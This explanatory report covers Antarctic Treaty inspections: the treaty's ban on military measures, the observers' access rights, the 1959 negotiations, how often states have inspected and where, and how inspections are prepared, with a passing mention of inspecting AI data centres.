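# Antarctic Treaty inspections as a check on peaceful use

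## The ban on military measures and the right to inspect

The Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, guarantees freedom of scientific research there and suspends the dispute over who owns the continent. Twelve states signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961. It also gives some of its members the right to inspect any station in Antarctica at any time, whoever runs it. Inspecting states send their own nationals rather than relying on an international agency, and they circulate the findings.

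The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted this right to inspect during the Cold War, when almost no agreements let rivals visit each other's facilities. Similar access might one day help states judge whether a rival's AI data centres are used peacefully. But how much inspectors can learn from a visit depends on the rules they work under and on what they are looking for. The Antarctic Treaty sets out its rules in a few short articles.

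### What the treaty forbids and allows

Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), published in the United Nations' treaty series, reserves Antarctica for "peaceful purposes only". It prohibits, among other things, "any measures of a military nature", such as military bases and fortifications, military manoeuvres, and tests of any type of weapon.

In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the American official who led a US inspection in 2020 warns against treating the three examples in Article I (bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests) as the whole ban. They illustrate military measures, which are themselves only one kind of non-peaceful use, so an activity could breach Article I without resembling any of them. This reading follows the wording closely, but the treaty defines neither "peaceful" nor "military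 nature". The less an activity resembles the listed examples, the more an accusation therefore depends on the accuser's own interpretation.

Article I bans weapons tests but not all military weapons, although the N.Z. Press Association's *Full Agreement on Antarctic* reported on the day of the signing that the treaty banned all such weapons from the continent. A rifle in a store-room would breach the article only if it formed part of a military measure or served another non-peaceful purpose.

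The second paragraph of Article I matters most to an inspector. It allows military personnel and equipment in Antarctica "for scientific research or for any other peaceful purpose". The drafters had little choice. Klotz explains in *America on the Ice* (1990) that the armed forces had a monopoly on many of the resources an Antarctic expedition needed. The US Navy had built all seven stations that American scientists used in 1957 and 1958. Three decades later, several hundred American service members still spent the summer in Antarctica, flying aircraft, running airfields and forecasting the weather, and the Argentine military played a major part in Argentina's programme.

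The exception for military personnel grew wider during the negotiations. An American draft had covered those engaged in peaceful scientific work, while the final text allows any peaceful purpose. Paul Daniels, the State Department's special adviser on Antarctica, told Soviet Ambassador Mikhail Menshikov over lunch at the Soviet embassy on 11 May 1959 that Washington was considering this change. When Menshikov remarked that it seemed "new", Daniels replied that the United States had never assumed its military would be there for anything else, and added that soldiers might be useful for carrying out inspections. The ambassador gave no sign of disagreement, according to Daniels's own record, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959).

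The presence of uniformed personnel, a naval icebreaker or a military transport plane therefore does not prove a breach of the treaty. Observers must determine what the people and equipment are there to do, which is hard when the same equipment has both civilian and military uses.

Article V is simpler and much easier to verify. It bans any nuclear explosion in Antarctica, including one with a peaceful aim such as excavation, and the disposal of radioactive waste there. An explosion or a waste dump is a physical fact, so an inspector who finds one doesn't need to argue about anyone's motives. States may still power a station or a ship with a reactor, as CSIS points out. *Cold Calculations*, a history of how the continent became an atom-free zone, argues that the United States initially opposed the ban. Under the article's second paragraph, if all the states with a vote under the treaty join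 a wider agreement on nuclear energy, the rules of that agreement will apply in Antarctica too. President Dwight Eisenhower had this in mind when he told the public, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty* (1959), that the ban held "pending general international agreement on the subject". Klotz reports that the clause had had no effect by 1990.

### Who may inspect

Article VII sets out the inspection right in five paragraphs. The first gives it to the Consultative Parties, the states entitled to take part in the meetings held under Article IX. There are 29 of them in 2026. The twelve original signatories hold the status permanently, and Belgium kept it even when it no longer maintained a station. A state that joins later must earn it by "conducting substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for instance by setting up a station or sending an expedition,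 and the treaty grants the status only while such activity continues. Poland was the first newcomer to qualify, in 1977. All other parties to the treaty must obey its rules and accept inspectors, but they cannot send their own.

The meeting is the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, or ATCM. The Consultative Parties first met in Canberra in July 1961, then roughly every two years, and have usually met every year since the early 1990s. In 1995 they began classifying what they adopt by its legal force. According to *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System*, a State Department handbook, a "Measure" binds the parties once every Consultative Party has approved it, a "Decision" settles internal business, and a "Resolution" only urges the parties to act. The checklists that inspectors carry fall into the last category. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance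 in the Antarctic Treaty System*, call them hortatory, though in practice they shape most visits.

Article IX lists "facilitation of the exercise of the rights of inspection" among the topics for consultative meetings, but its last paragraph allows states to use their treaty rights from the day the treaty took effect, whether or not a meeting has adopted measures to facilitate them. Without this provision, a government that disliked inspections could have delayed them for years by refusing to agree on a procedure.

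The treaty calls its inspectors "observers". Each must be a national of the Consultative Party that appoints them. The appointing state must give the observers' names to every other Consultative Party and notify those parties when an appointment ends. Article VII does not allow other states to reject an observer, and it does not require the appointing state to announce where or when its observers will go. It also does not limit the number of observers. An earlier draft did, until Daniels and a Soviet diplomat, Yuri Filippov, agreed in April 1959 that both sides could probably do without a limit.

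### What the observers may see

Paragraph 2 gives every observer "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". Paragraph 3 requires hosts to keep all stations, including their installations and equipment, open to inspection at all times. A station leader therefore cannot legally keep an observer out of any building or postpone an inspection, though weather and courtesy may limit access in practice.

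Paragraph 3 of Article VII lists places and things, and the article does not mention papers, computer files, interviews or samples. American officials noticed the gap almost at once. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of State's Antarctic files for 1961–62 proposed that American personnel should stop a foreign observer from examining any document marked "Secret" or "Confidential", except as needed to confirm that it was a document. Stations and ships open to inspection were to keep as few classified papers as possible. Observers would still have had complete freedom of access to the rooms and cabinets where such papers were kept, but could not have read them. The writer described this as one of the first steps in the development of "inspection law", although in 1959 the same department had demanded a right to inspect "all activities" in Antarctica.

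Ships and aircraft are open to inspection only "at points of discharging or embarking cargoes or personnel". An observer may board a supply ship while it unloads at the ice edge, but has no right to stop the same ship at sea. Article VI applies the treaty to everything south of 60 degrees south, including the ice shelves, but leaves all states' rights on the high seas within that area unaffected. Warships and military aircraft may cross the high seas freely, so Klotz observes that a government could send armed forces into the Antarctic region and still comply with the treaty, provided they stayed on the high seas. The U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, which U.S. delegates took to the conference in October 1959, listed the exclusion of the high seas among the provisions they should strongly support.

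The drafters deliberately left open where the high seas begin. A state that claims part of Antarctica may also claim the waters off its coast, but states that reject the claim will regard those waters as high seas. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, later testified that the negotiators had left the definition "indefinite" because the issue was so controversial.

Paragraph 4 allows aerial observation at any time over any or all areas. The right belongs directly to the Consultative Parties, and the paragraph does not require them to appoint observers for a flight. Aircraft can cover places that a ground party would struggle to reach, but only the outside of a building is visible from the air.

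The last paragraph concerns advance notice, and it binds every member of the treaty, with or without a vote. Each must tell the others beforehand about three things:

- all expeditions to or within Antarctica by its ships or nationals, and all expeditions that it organises or that set out from its territory;
- all stations that its nationals occupy;
- any military personnel or equipment that it intends to bring in under the exception in Article I.

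States now file this information through the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), an online system that the treaty's secretariat maintains, though many file it late or in part. In principle, the notice lets inspectors compare what a state announced with what is on the ground, without judging purposes. An army engineer's presence may be lawful if the operating state announced it in advance, but without that notice the state is in breach of paragraph 5, whatever the engineer was doing there.

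Under Article VIII, observers and their accompanying staff are subject only to the jurisdiction of their own country while they are in Antarctica to carry out their duties. The rule is clear for observers, and they need it because seven governments regard parts of Antarctica as their own territory and might otherwise claim the right to arrest a foreign inspector there. It also covers scientists whom states exchange between expeditions and stations, but not tourists or business travellers, and lawyers have long complained about the resulting gaps.

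### Why rivals agreed to it in 1959

Those seven governments are Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, and there had already been incidents between the rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. During the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, twelve nations worked at some sixty stations on the continent. The Soviet Union was one of them, and it showed no sign of leaving. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* noted that three of the four active Soviet bases stood on land that Australia claimed. After the launch of Sputnik, a few commentators imagined Soviet missiles or submarines operating from the ice.

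Eisenhower's government decided to negotiate with the Soviets despite the doubts of its Joint Chiefs of Staff. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) quotes the reasoning from the files: "Failure to invite them would not cause them to leave." On 2 May 1958, the United States sent invitations to the eleven other countries with Antarctic research programmes. The countries' diplomats held about sixty confidential meetings and settled many of the issues before the formal conference opened on 15 October 1959.

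The negotiators first had to deal with territorial claims. Article IV, which builds on an idea of the Chilean diplomat Julio Escudero, freezes them. A state that signs neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. The balance between states with claims and states that rejected them was delicate. As the conference began, France offered a draft without the clause protecting states that refuse to recognise claims, and the Americans answered that they considered such a clause essential, as Phleger reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*.

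The inspection right could hardly have worked without Article IV, which froze the territorial claims. Otherwise, asking a claimant's permission to visit would have seemed to recognise its claim, and visiting without permission would have seemed to defy it. Under the freeze, a visit has no bearing on sovereignty. In 2020, American observers did not inform New Zealand when they visited Ross Sea stations in the sector it claims. The claimants also had their own reasons to want the military bans. CSIS argues that they did not want their homelands threatened from land they claimed but could not administer.

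Soviet consent is more surprising. Press and McGee describe on-site inspection of national facilities as a persistent sticking point for Moscow throughout this period. Yet at the lunch in May 1959, Menshikov told Daniels that he foresaw no major difficulties with the article on observers. After two more talks that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments still disagreed only about which states could join later and how to settle disputes. Moscow had thus accepted inspection in substance five months before the conference met, probably in part because it had little to lose. Foreign observers would see a handful of research stations thousands of miles from Soviet territory, and in exchange Soviet observers could visit every American station. If so, the precedent is weaker than it looks, because a secretive state was agreeing to open sites where it had little to hide.

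The United States would not sign the treaty without a right of inspection. Its position paper of October 1959 listed "an effective right of inspection by the U.S." as the second essential provision, after peaceful use. The paper also named the Soviet Union and the seven claimants as parties without which the United States should not sign. The American government also hoped that success in Antarctica would ease later agreements with the Soviet Union on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament. Phleger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the inspection provisions would protect the parties against violations and should also be "a valuable source of practical experience in the detailed processes of international inspection".

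When the committee opened its public hearing on 14 June 1960, several witnesses called the treaty a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union, according to a newspaper report headed *Antarctic Treaty*. Some members of Congress wanted the United States to claim territory instead. According to Muntean, the treaty's opponents in the Senate doubted that the Soviets would keep it. The Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21.

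The United States had such difficulty conducting joint inspections with other countries during the Korean War that it insisted on a right each state could use alone. The treaty accordingly provides for no neutral inspection team and created no standing body that could have run one. Several delegations had proposed a permanent institution, but the idea found little support, and Klotz records that the Latin American states feared it would gradually erode their claims. The advantage of individual inspection is that a Consultative Party with suspicions can investigate without a committee being able to stop it. But every report then comes from a government with interests of its own, and the treaty has no impartial inspectorate to confirm or correct it.

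### What the Environmental Protocol added

For thirty years the treaty was mainly an agreement about peace and science. In the 1980s its members negotiated a convention to regulate mining, but it collapsed in 1989 when France and Australia refused to ratify it. They then decided to ban mining instead. The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, opened for signature in Madrid on 4 October 1991, prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research and sets rules for protecting the Antarctic environment. It entered into force on 14 January 1998.

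Article 14 of the Protocol provides for inspections to promote environmental protection and ensure that states comply with the Protocol. It relies on the observers and access rights of Article VII, and adds steps for handling the observers' reports. Article VII already covered observance of the whole treaty, and American teams were reporting possible breaches of environmental measures in the 1980s. The Protocol made the environment an explicit ground for inspection and gave inspectors a much longer list of obligations to check.

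An inspection of fuel tanks and waste stores is useful even to a government whose real worry is military, because the observer walks through the same buildings as one looking for a breach of Article I.

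## How often the right has been used, by whom and where

The Consultative Parties had carried out 60 inspections by February 2020, according to treaty secretariat figures cited by CSIS. *The utility of inspections* (Harding, Strachan and Innes, 2016), a paper for a postgraduate certificate at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, had already put the number at 386. Both figures are probably sound, because they count different things.

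An inspection is a programme of visits by one state or several together in a single season, and most inspections cover several sites. The Canterbury paper apparently counted every site visit. The Republic of Korea's *Rethinking Antarctic Treaty inspections; patterns, uses and scopes for improvements* (2016) supports this reading. It used the records of the consultative meetings to count 52 inspections by 23 states up to the end of the 2014/15 season. Harding and colleagues also give 23 states. The same activity thus amounts to 52 inspections or 386 site visits, an average of between seven and eight visits per inspection.

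Individual inspections can differ greatly from that average. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections* describes a February 2005 trip in which observers from the United Kingdom, Peru and Australia sailed on a Royal Navy icebreaker to 14 working stations, eight closed ones and five historic sites. In December 2016 Australian observers visited only the American station at the South Pole and the specially managed area around it, but that trip and the 2005 one each count as one inspection.

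At least two more have followed since February 2020. Australia inspected two stations and a ship in December 2023, and the United States inspected stations of four countries in January 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting 11 to 21 May, 2026, Hiroshima* (2026) records that the parties welcomed the American report. The total therefore stood at 62 or more by then. Together these counts give a rough pace:

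| Period | Inspections | Average per season |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 to 1984 | 13 | 0.6 |
| 1985 to 2014/15 | 39 | 1.3 |
| 2015/16 to 2019/20 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2020/21 to 2025/26 | at least 2 | at least 0.3 |

Totals disagree even for a single country and a single author. William Muntean's CSIS piece credits the United States with 17 inspections by early 2020, but his *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026) numbers the January 2026 inspection as the sixteenth, which would make the 2020 inspection the fifteenth.

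The lower figure fits the American government's own numbering. The U.S. State Department called its 2006 inspection the twelfth and dated the previous one to 2001. Two more in 2012 and one in 2020 bring the total to 15. But the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States' *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), a working paper that draws on the secretariat's records, also lists an American inspection in 2005. Britain and New Zealand are listed for the same year, so this was probably a joint visit. The American government evidently does not count it as an inspection of its own, because the U.S. State Department's *Antarctica* (2012) described a visit with Russia in January 2012 as the first joint inspection by either country.

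That accounts for one of the two extra inspections. The other is harder to trace. The count may include a lesser visit, since CSIS mentions two American inspections since 2013 but only one "full" inspection in the past decade.

Australian figures are also inconsistent. In *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*, the Australian Antarctic Division called the 2020 programme the country's tenth. Australia has carried out only one more since, in 2023, yet the Division now counts inspections on 12 occasions. Discrepancies of one or two can be expected because each government decides for itself whether a trip counts as one inspection, two, or another country's.

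### The first inspections

New Zealand was the first to use the right, inspecting two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole, in 1963. Australia and Britain also inspected American stations that year, according to a newspaper report of December 1966, *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica*. All three countries were allies of the United States, so the visits tested the inspection procedure more than anyone's good faith.

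The United States followed in 1964, inspecting two Soviet stations and others run by Argentina, Britain, Chile, France and New Zealand. American negotiators had wanted this kind of inspection when they made access a condition of signing the treaty. But the planners worried that unannounced visits might damage the cooperation the treaty was meant to protect. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, therefore reminded the team that all the states active in Antarctica had been "both friendly and cooperative" towards the United States there, and that American policy was to preserve and improve those relations.

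According to CSIS, the United States inspected unannounced to show that it did not rely on the treaty's words alone, and it kept the tone friendly and published its findings to persuade the Soviet Union that on-site inspectors need not be hostile. It also helped that the team visited close allies' stations, since a Soviet station leader then had no more reason to take offence than a New Zealand one.

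The United States was still interested in the Soviet stations. For the next inspection, in the summer of 1966–67, its new observers included the U.S. State Department's country director for Soviet affairs and the deputy director of its staff for exchanges with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The department's *Report of United States observers on inspection of Antarctic stations* (1967) covers Argentine, Australian, French, Japanese, South African, British and Soviet stations, so the inspection again included both allies and rivals.

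The United States carried out eight of the 13 inspections before 1985. Argentina inspected in 1965 and 1966. Australia, now among the most active inspectors, made only one inspection in the treaty's first 20 years.

### More inspecting states, but few regular ones

Twelve countries carried out inspections in the treaty's first three decades and 22 in the next three. CSIS takes this as evidence that interest in inspections is not purely American and did not end with the Cold War. *Antarctic Treaty*, a treaty profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation concerned with weapons of mass destruction, lists all 23 states that had taken part in inspections by 2015. Six Consultative Parties are not on the list: Bulgaria, Ecuador, India, Poland, Ukraine and Uruguay.

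Fewer states inspect regularly than these totals suggest. According to the 2017 working paper, 20 states took part in inspections after 1998, and 12 of them did so only once. Britain and the United States each took part in five and Australia in four. Many of the occasional inspectors were probably guests of other states. The Republic of Korea observes that a well-prepared state often organises an inspection and then invites others to join, and that the organisers tend to be original signatories. A government without ships or aircraft can take part by joining another state's inspection, but it still cannot choose by itself which station to inspect.

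The United Kingdom has made the most use of joint inspections, which account for seven of its eight. The eight inspections covered 138 sites, far more than any other country has visited, including the United States, which has carried out the most inspections. The British total averages about 17 sites per inspection and would amount to more than a third of the 386 site visits in the Canterbury paper.

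British inspections can be large. In January and February 1993, British, Italian and South Korean observers inspected 11 permanent stations, five summer stations and three tourist ships, according to the catalogue entry for their report, *Antarctic Treaty*.

The Soviet Union made little use of the right it had accepted in 1959. CSIS suggests that Moscow's opposition to inspections elsewhere outweighed its curiosity about American stations. A government that rejected foreign inspectors at home would have found it awkward to send its own abroad. The only Russian inspections CSIS describes took place in January and December 2012, both jointly with the United States. American and Russian diplomats led the January team together.

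Those two inspections were also unusual because the United States and Russia, former adversaries, inspected other countries' stations together instead of checking each other. In 2012, during a brief improvement in relations between the two, their observers visited India's Bharati station and China's Zhongshan station, which no one had inspected before.

China has carried out only two inspections, in 1990 and 2015, since it gained Consultative status in 1985. In the same period it has gone from newcomer to operator of five stations, which has given other states far more reason to inspect it.

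Inspections stopped for nearly four years after February 2020. The pandemic disrupted Antarctic travel, even after most borders had reopened. Australia ended the gap by inspecting the French stations in December 2023, and the United States did not inspect again until January 2026. American inspections had slowed well before the pandemic, and CSIS criticised the US government for making only one full inspection in ten years.

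The value of inspections as a check on military use depends partly on who carries them out, but the totals count a New Zealand inspection of an American station the same as an American inspection of a Soviet one. American observers repeatedly inspected Soviet and later Russian stations, including Bellingshausen, on King George Island, in 1980 and 2006. But a country whose stations few rivals could reach could have been inspected often, mostly by friendly countries.

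### Where the observers go

The Antarctic Peninsula, which lies closest to South America and has many stations, is the most inspected region. Dronning Maud Land, south of Africa, comes second in the Korean paper because it has good air links. German and South African observers inspected four stations there in 2013, including Norway's Troll and Britain's Halley VI, according to the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. King George Island is the easiest place to inspect because several countries have built stations close together there.

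Territorial claims strengthen the pattern. Only two of Britain's eight inspections took place outside the area it claims, and Argentina and Chile made all six of theirs inside their own claimed areas. CSIS suggests that claimants inspect these areas because they already have ships, aircraft and experience there, and because they want to know what other countries are doing on land they regard as theirs. Where the three claims overlap, all three governments have reason to inspect the same stretch of coast.

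Australia is the main exception, having sent observers to the Ross Sea, Dronning Maud Land and the Peninsula as well as to East Antarctica, where its own claim lies. Australian observers were the first to inspect several stations, including South Korea's Jang Bogo station, two Chinese facilities and a Belarusian station in 2020.

No one corrects for these preferences. The Environmental Protocol allows the consultative meeting to designate observers itself, and France argued in 2017 that this could help pick the right targets, but the meeting had never used the power. That year's working paper asked governments only to consider how often a facility had been inspected and to think about including some that had never been inspected.

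Observers also inspect stations more often than the ships that supply them. *Failing to learn from inspections*, a 2015 editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, covers ten years of inspections by 15 countries. Observers visited more than 50 stations, some of them several times, but only 10 ships, along with 13 historic monuments and eight specially protected areas. Some of those ships were probably cruise vessels, since tourism has become a regular subject of inspections. L'Astrolabe, which supplies the French stations, had its first inspection in 2023. The small number of ship inspections is a weakness in checking compliance with Article I, because heavy equipment for a coastal station normally arrives by ship.

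States seldom use their right of aerial observation. Australian observers viewed Russia's Molodezhnaya station from the air in 2010 and Leningradskaya, a mothballed Russian station, in 2011. Press and McGee recommend more such flights for states that cannot easily land a team, but acknowledge that the great majority of inspections still involve people on the ground.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Report of the United States Antarctic Inspection, February 3-28, 1989* (1989) covers an inspection made in the southern summer, and other inspections also fall in that season, between November and March. About 40 stations stay open all year. For much of the winter, ships and most aircraft cannot get through, so station staff can be fairly sure that no observer will arrive. New equipment cannot come in during this period either, but staff can still use what is already there.

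### Facilities without a visit

The 2017 working paper lists 40 facilities that no one had inspected since 1998, the year the Protocol took effect. It records no inspections at all for 34 of them.

The list overstates the gap in inspections. Sixteen of the entries are camps and two are refuges, some of them little more than a landing strip or a shelter. Of the 22 stations, 17 open only in summer, and the United States pointed out that some had stood unused for years. The other five are occupied all year: Belgrano II and Orcadas (Argentina), Mirny and Progress (Russia) and Dumont d'Urville (France). The continent had about 40 year-round stations, so observers had reached most of the places where people live through the winter.

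In other ways, the list understates the gaps in inspection. It was developed from a 2012 paper and omits newer stations such as Jang Bogo, which opened in 2014 and was not inspected until 2020. It also omits Molodezhnaya station, which observers had not visited on the ground since 1983, presumably because the compilers counted the Australian flight of 2010 as an inspection.

Governments disagreed about how much the omissions mattered. Germany, Spain and South Africa wanted to circulate the list so that future inspections could include the missing stations. France replied that a lack of earlier inspections could not be the first or only reason to choose a site, and Australia preferred to spend limited resources on major facilities with greater environmental risks. Australia's argument makes sense for fuel spills and sewage but is less convincing for Article I, since a small summer station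 could easily hold an antenna or a store of instruments.

Observers have inspected at least three, and probably four, of the 40 facilities since 2017. In December 2023 the Australians inspected Dumont d'Urville and the nearby Robert Guillard station, listed as the camp at Cap Prud'homme. The American inspection of January 2026 included Progress, the Russian station in the Larsemann Hills of East Antarctica. The Australian station inspected in the same hills was almost certainly Law-Racovita-Negoita, a summer base shared with Romania and also on the list.

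The Australian and American inspections since 2017 did not reach Belgrano II, last visited in 1982 according to the list; Mirny, last inspected in the mid-1990s; Kunlun, China's summer station high on the inland ice; or Russkaya, a Russian station dating from 1980. Other states may have visited some of these stations. But one would expect Russkaya to be overlooked, because it is in the one sector that no country claims and so has no claimant with a special interest in watching it.

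### How long a station waits

The figures allow a rough estimate of how often a typical station receives observers. It needs four assumptions:

- Antarctica has 76 stations, 40 open all year and 36 in summer only. This is the Australian Antarctic Division's count from 2020, and there were fewer in earlier decades.
- The 386 site visits took place over 53 summers, from 1962/63 to 2014/15, or about 7.3 a year.
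- Stations made up somewhere between 62 per cent of the sites visited, as in the ten years that the editorial covers, and all of them.
- Observers spread their visits evenly.

If every site visit was to a station, 7.3 visits a year among 76 stations works out to one visit per station about every 10 years. If only 62 per cent were to stations, there were 4.5 station visits a year, or one per station about every 17 years. The ten-year figures give a similar result, since more than 50 station visits in a decade is at least five a year, or an average of one per station at least every 15 years or so.

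Ten to 17 years is much longer than a typical Antarctic posting. At Britain's Rothera station in 2006, staff who stayed for the winter usually had contracts of 18 to 30 months, so most people in such posts would never meet an observer if their station was inspected at the average rate. Even McMurdo, the main American hub and the first station inspected, had no inspections between the Protocol's adoption in 1991 and January 2005.

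The assumption of even spreading is plainly false, as the known visits to six stations show:

| Station | Operator | Known visits on the ground | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang Bogo, Ross Sea | South Korea | January and February 2020 | a few weeks |
| Esperanza, Antarctic Peninsula | Argentina | 1980, 1993, 2006 | 13 years or less |
| Zhongshan, East Antarctica | China | 2012, 2026 | 14 years or less |
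| Dumont d'Urville, East Antarctica | France | 1995, 2023 | 28 years |
| Molodezhnaya, East Antarctica | Russia | 1983, 2020 | 37 years |
| Progress, East Antarctica | Russia | 2026 | 37 years from opening to first visit |

Esperanza may well have had other visits between those dates, which would make the contrast with Molodezhnaya even greater. Jang Bogo went six years without an inspection, and then Australian and American teams both inspected it in the same summer. The second team could check the first team's findings, but it might have learned more at a station that no one had inspected.

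Stations have been inspected far less often since 2020 than the long-run average. The two inspections known from the six summers up to early 2026 covered at least six stations, or about one a year. At that rate, the average station would go about 76 years between inspections. Six summers that include a pandemic are too few for a forecast, and any inspection missing from the count would shorten that interval. Still, observers would have to visit four or five times as many stations each year to return to the lower of the two long-run rates.

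## Preparing an inspection

A government that inspects once every few years has few chances to see a rival's stations, so much of what it can learn depends on choices it makes before the trip. Nine Consultative Parties described how they make these choices in reply to a questionnaire, and the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States summarised the answers in a 2017 working paper. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an alliance of environmental groups, also replied, but Russia and China, two of the four states with the most stations, did not.

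### Purpose and sites

Inspections rarely have a single purpose. According to Muntean, the United States went to the Larsemann Hills in January 2026 to answer questions about possible threats to its national security, but the State Department also mentioned mining, station safety and scientific research in its announcement.

According to CSIS, the American team of 2020 also had mixed reasons for choosing its five sites near the Ross Sea. One reason was a runway that Italy was building 200 miles from McMurdo. Flights that cannot land at McMurdo in bad weather have to return to New Zealand, and the new runway might give them a closer alternative. The Americans also worried that an emergency at one of the neighbouring stations would draw on McMurdo's limited resources.

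Inspecting for several purposes helps diplomatically, because if inspectors also ask about runways and rescue plans, the station leader need not take the visit as an accusation. But each topic leaves the team less time for the others.

The purpose of an inspection also affects whether to choose stations that inspectors have neglected or stations that pose more risk, a question on which governments disagreed in 2017. For Article I, the best signs of risk are new construction, equipment with a possible military use and a government that gives no advance notice. The American choice in 2020 met both criteria, because the United States had last inspected the area in 2012, and since then South Korea had opened a station and Italy and China had started building.

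Five of the nine governments wanted inspectors to include tourist facilities. Australia replied that inspections are primarily for checking what states do, and that other tools are available for private operators. Australia has the better argument where the concern is military, because visiting tourist camps leaves inspectors less time for government stations.

Argentina worried that inspecting specially protected areas would add to the human traffic that the protection is meant to keep out. The United States still inspected one in 2020 to show that protected status does not exempt an area from inspection. If it did, a country could easily use a protected area to hide activities the treaty bans.

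### The team

Several governments expected a team to include an environmental expert, an operations manager, someone with a scientific background and a policy or legal expert. Together they should be able to judge the condition of fuel tanks and sewage systems, understand the research, give first aid and document what they see. Norway and Britain did not want to prescribe a team's composition, and Germany argued that a small team should be free to cover only part of the checklist.

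The working paper's list of skills includes heritage conservation but not knowledge of military equipment or of radio and satellite electronics. The list suits environmental inspections, which most of the answers concerned, but the omission is a serious gap for a team checking Article I. The American team of 2020 filled this gap with national security experts from the State Department and the Coast Guard, who worked with specialists from the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Every member could collect information on any topic. The other American inspection between 2013 and early 2024 included no national security officials.

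Language skills matter almost as much as technical knowledge, because observers learn a good deal by talking to staff. France and the United States wanted at least one team member who spoke the staff's native language, while South Africa thought a translator would be enough. One person can fill two roles, as when Australia sent only three observers to Japanese and Russian sites in January 2010. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia makes flying inspections*, they were the Division's director, its policy manager and a diplomat who also translated from Japanese and Russian. They took overnight survival training before setting out.

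A government must also decide whether to inspect alone or with others. A joint team can share costs and draw on more languages and skills. South Africa thought a joint team would also be more objective. Argentina suggested that one state could provide the transport while the other did the research and drafted the report. It also preferred a balanced team to the common arrangement of an organiser inviting a single guest.

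Australia found joint inspections harder to plan than inspections by a single state, and Germany advised against involving more than three states. The United States, which has inspected both alone and jointly, wanted no official preference for either. It pointed out that early planning would let more states take part, but that a government that wants surprise can tell few others in advance.

ASOC proposed that a state invite observers from several countries to its own stations and transport them there. This would give governments access to remote stations they could not reach on their own. But the host would choose the time and place, so the visit would be a much weaker check on military use.

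After choosing its team, the inspecting state must send the observers' names to the other Consultative Parties. The United States did so in December 2019, about two months before its inspection. It also listed each observer's agency, but not the team's destinations or goals. Other governments could expect an American inspection that season without knowing which stations to prepare. The list included the Coast Guard, which might have suggested that the team would come by sea.

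### The documents

The governments recommended starting with earlier inspection reports on the same station. They also listed the environmental evaluations that states write for large building projects, the websites of national Antarctic programmes, and the databases of the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research and the Council of Managers of National Antarctic Programs (COMNAP). France asked how inspection teams could access these databases, so access was evidently not automatic.

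The most important source for preparing an inspection is the information the station's government has filed in the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES). Governments used to send advance notices as diplomatic notes, but in 2012 they agreed to use the EIES instead. They file their plans before the season and an annual report after it.

Japan's annual report for 2025/26, in a committee paper from its science ministry, MEXT (2026), shows the kind of information an inspector can find in such reports. The entry for Syowa station gives its coordinates, founding date, medical facilities and maximum population of 130, which observers can compare with the beds and people they see. The section for future research plans is empty because the ministry intended to submit them in the autumn, after settling the next expedition's programme. Even when a government files its report, a team preparing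 in the middle of the year therefore has to rely largely on the previous season's information.

Only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties submitted an annual report for every year of the decade to 2023, according to CSIS. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023) records that the share of annual reports submitted had fallen from 94 to 72 per cent. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, and began building its fifth station during that period. By early 2024 it had filed for the two latest seasons.

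The reports governments submit usually omit some topics, and almost no government reports its military personnel and equipment, although Article VII requires it. The secretariat suggested that reporting may have declined because the data are hard to obtain, the questions are hard to understand, the answers seem to be of little use, or national programmes struggle to find and train staff to enter the data. These reasons could well explain missing research plans, but they are less convincing for military personnel, since governments presumably know whether they have sent any to Antarctica.

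If a government leaves the entry on soldiers and military equipment blank, observers cannot properly compare what it announced with what they find. The blank may mean that a station has neither, or only that nobody filled in the form. Governments also fail to give notice so often that observers can infer little about their intentions from a missing notice.

At the 2023 meeting, some parties expressed disappointment at the gaps, and all agreed that it was important to simplify the system. The secretariat offered to train staff and proposed a comprehensive review of the information that governments must exchange.

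Three years later, at Hiroshima, the parties adopted a Resolution on the subject. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), it recommends that the governments of Consultative Parties "redouble efforts" to use the EIES for the exchanges that the treaty and the Protocol require. This adds some pressure but no new duty. Until filing improves, observers will have to ask the station's staff for much of the information that should have been in the EIES.

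Some governments complete the inspection checklist for their own stations before a team arrives. Argentina, which does this, argued that it reduces paperwork during the visit and leaves more time for looking around. Norway was wary of filling in too much beforehand, because the most interesting information is what a team finds on the spot. The preamble to the *Antarctic Inspection Checklists* supports Norway's main point, stating that the purpose of an inspection is to verify through observation and that a report should make clear which information the team observed.

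### Transport and cheaper ways of looking

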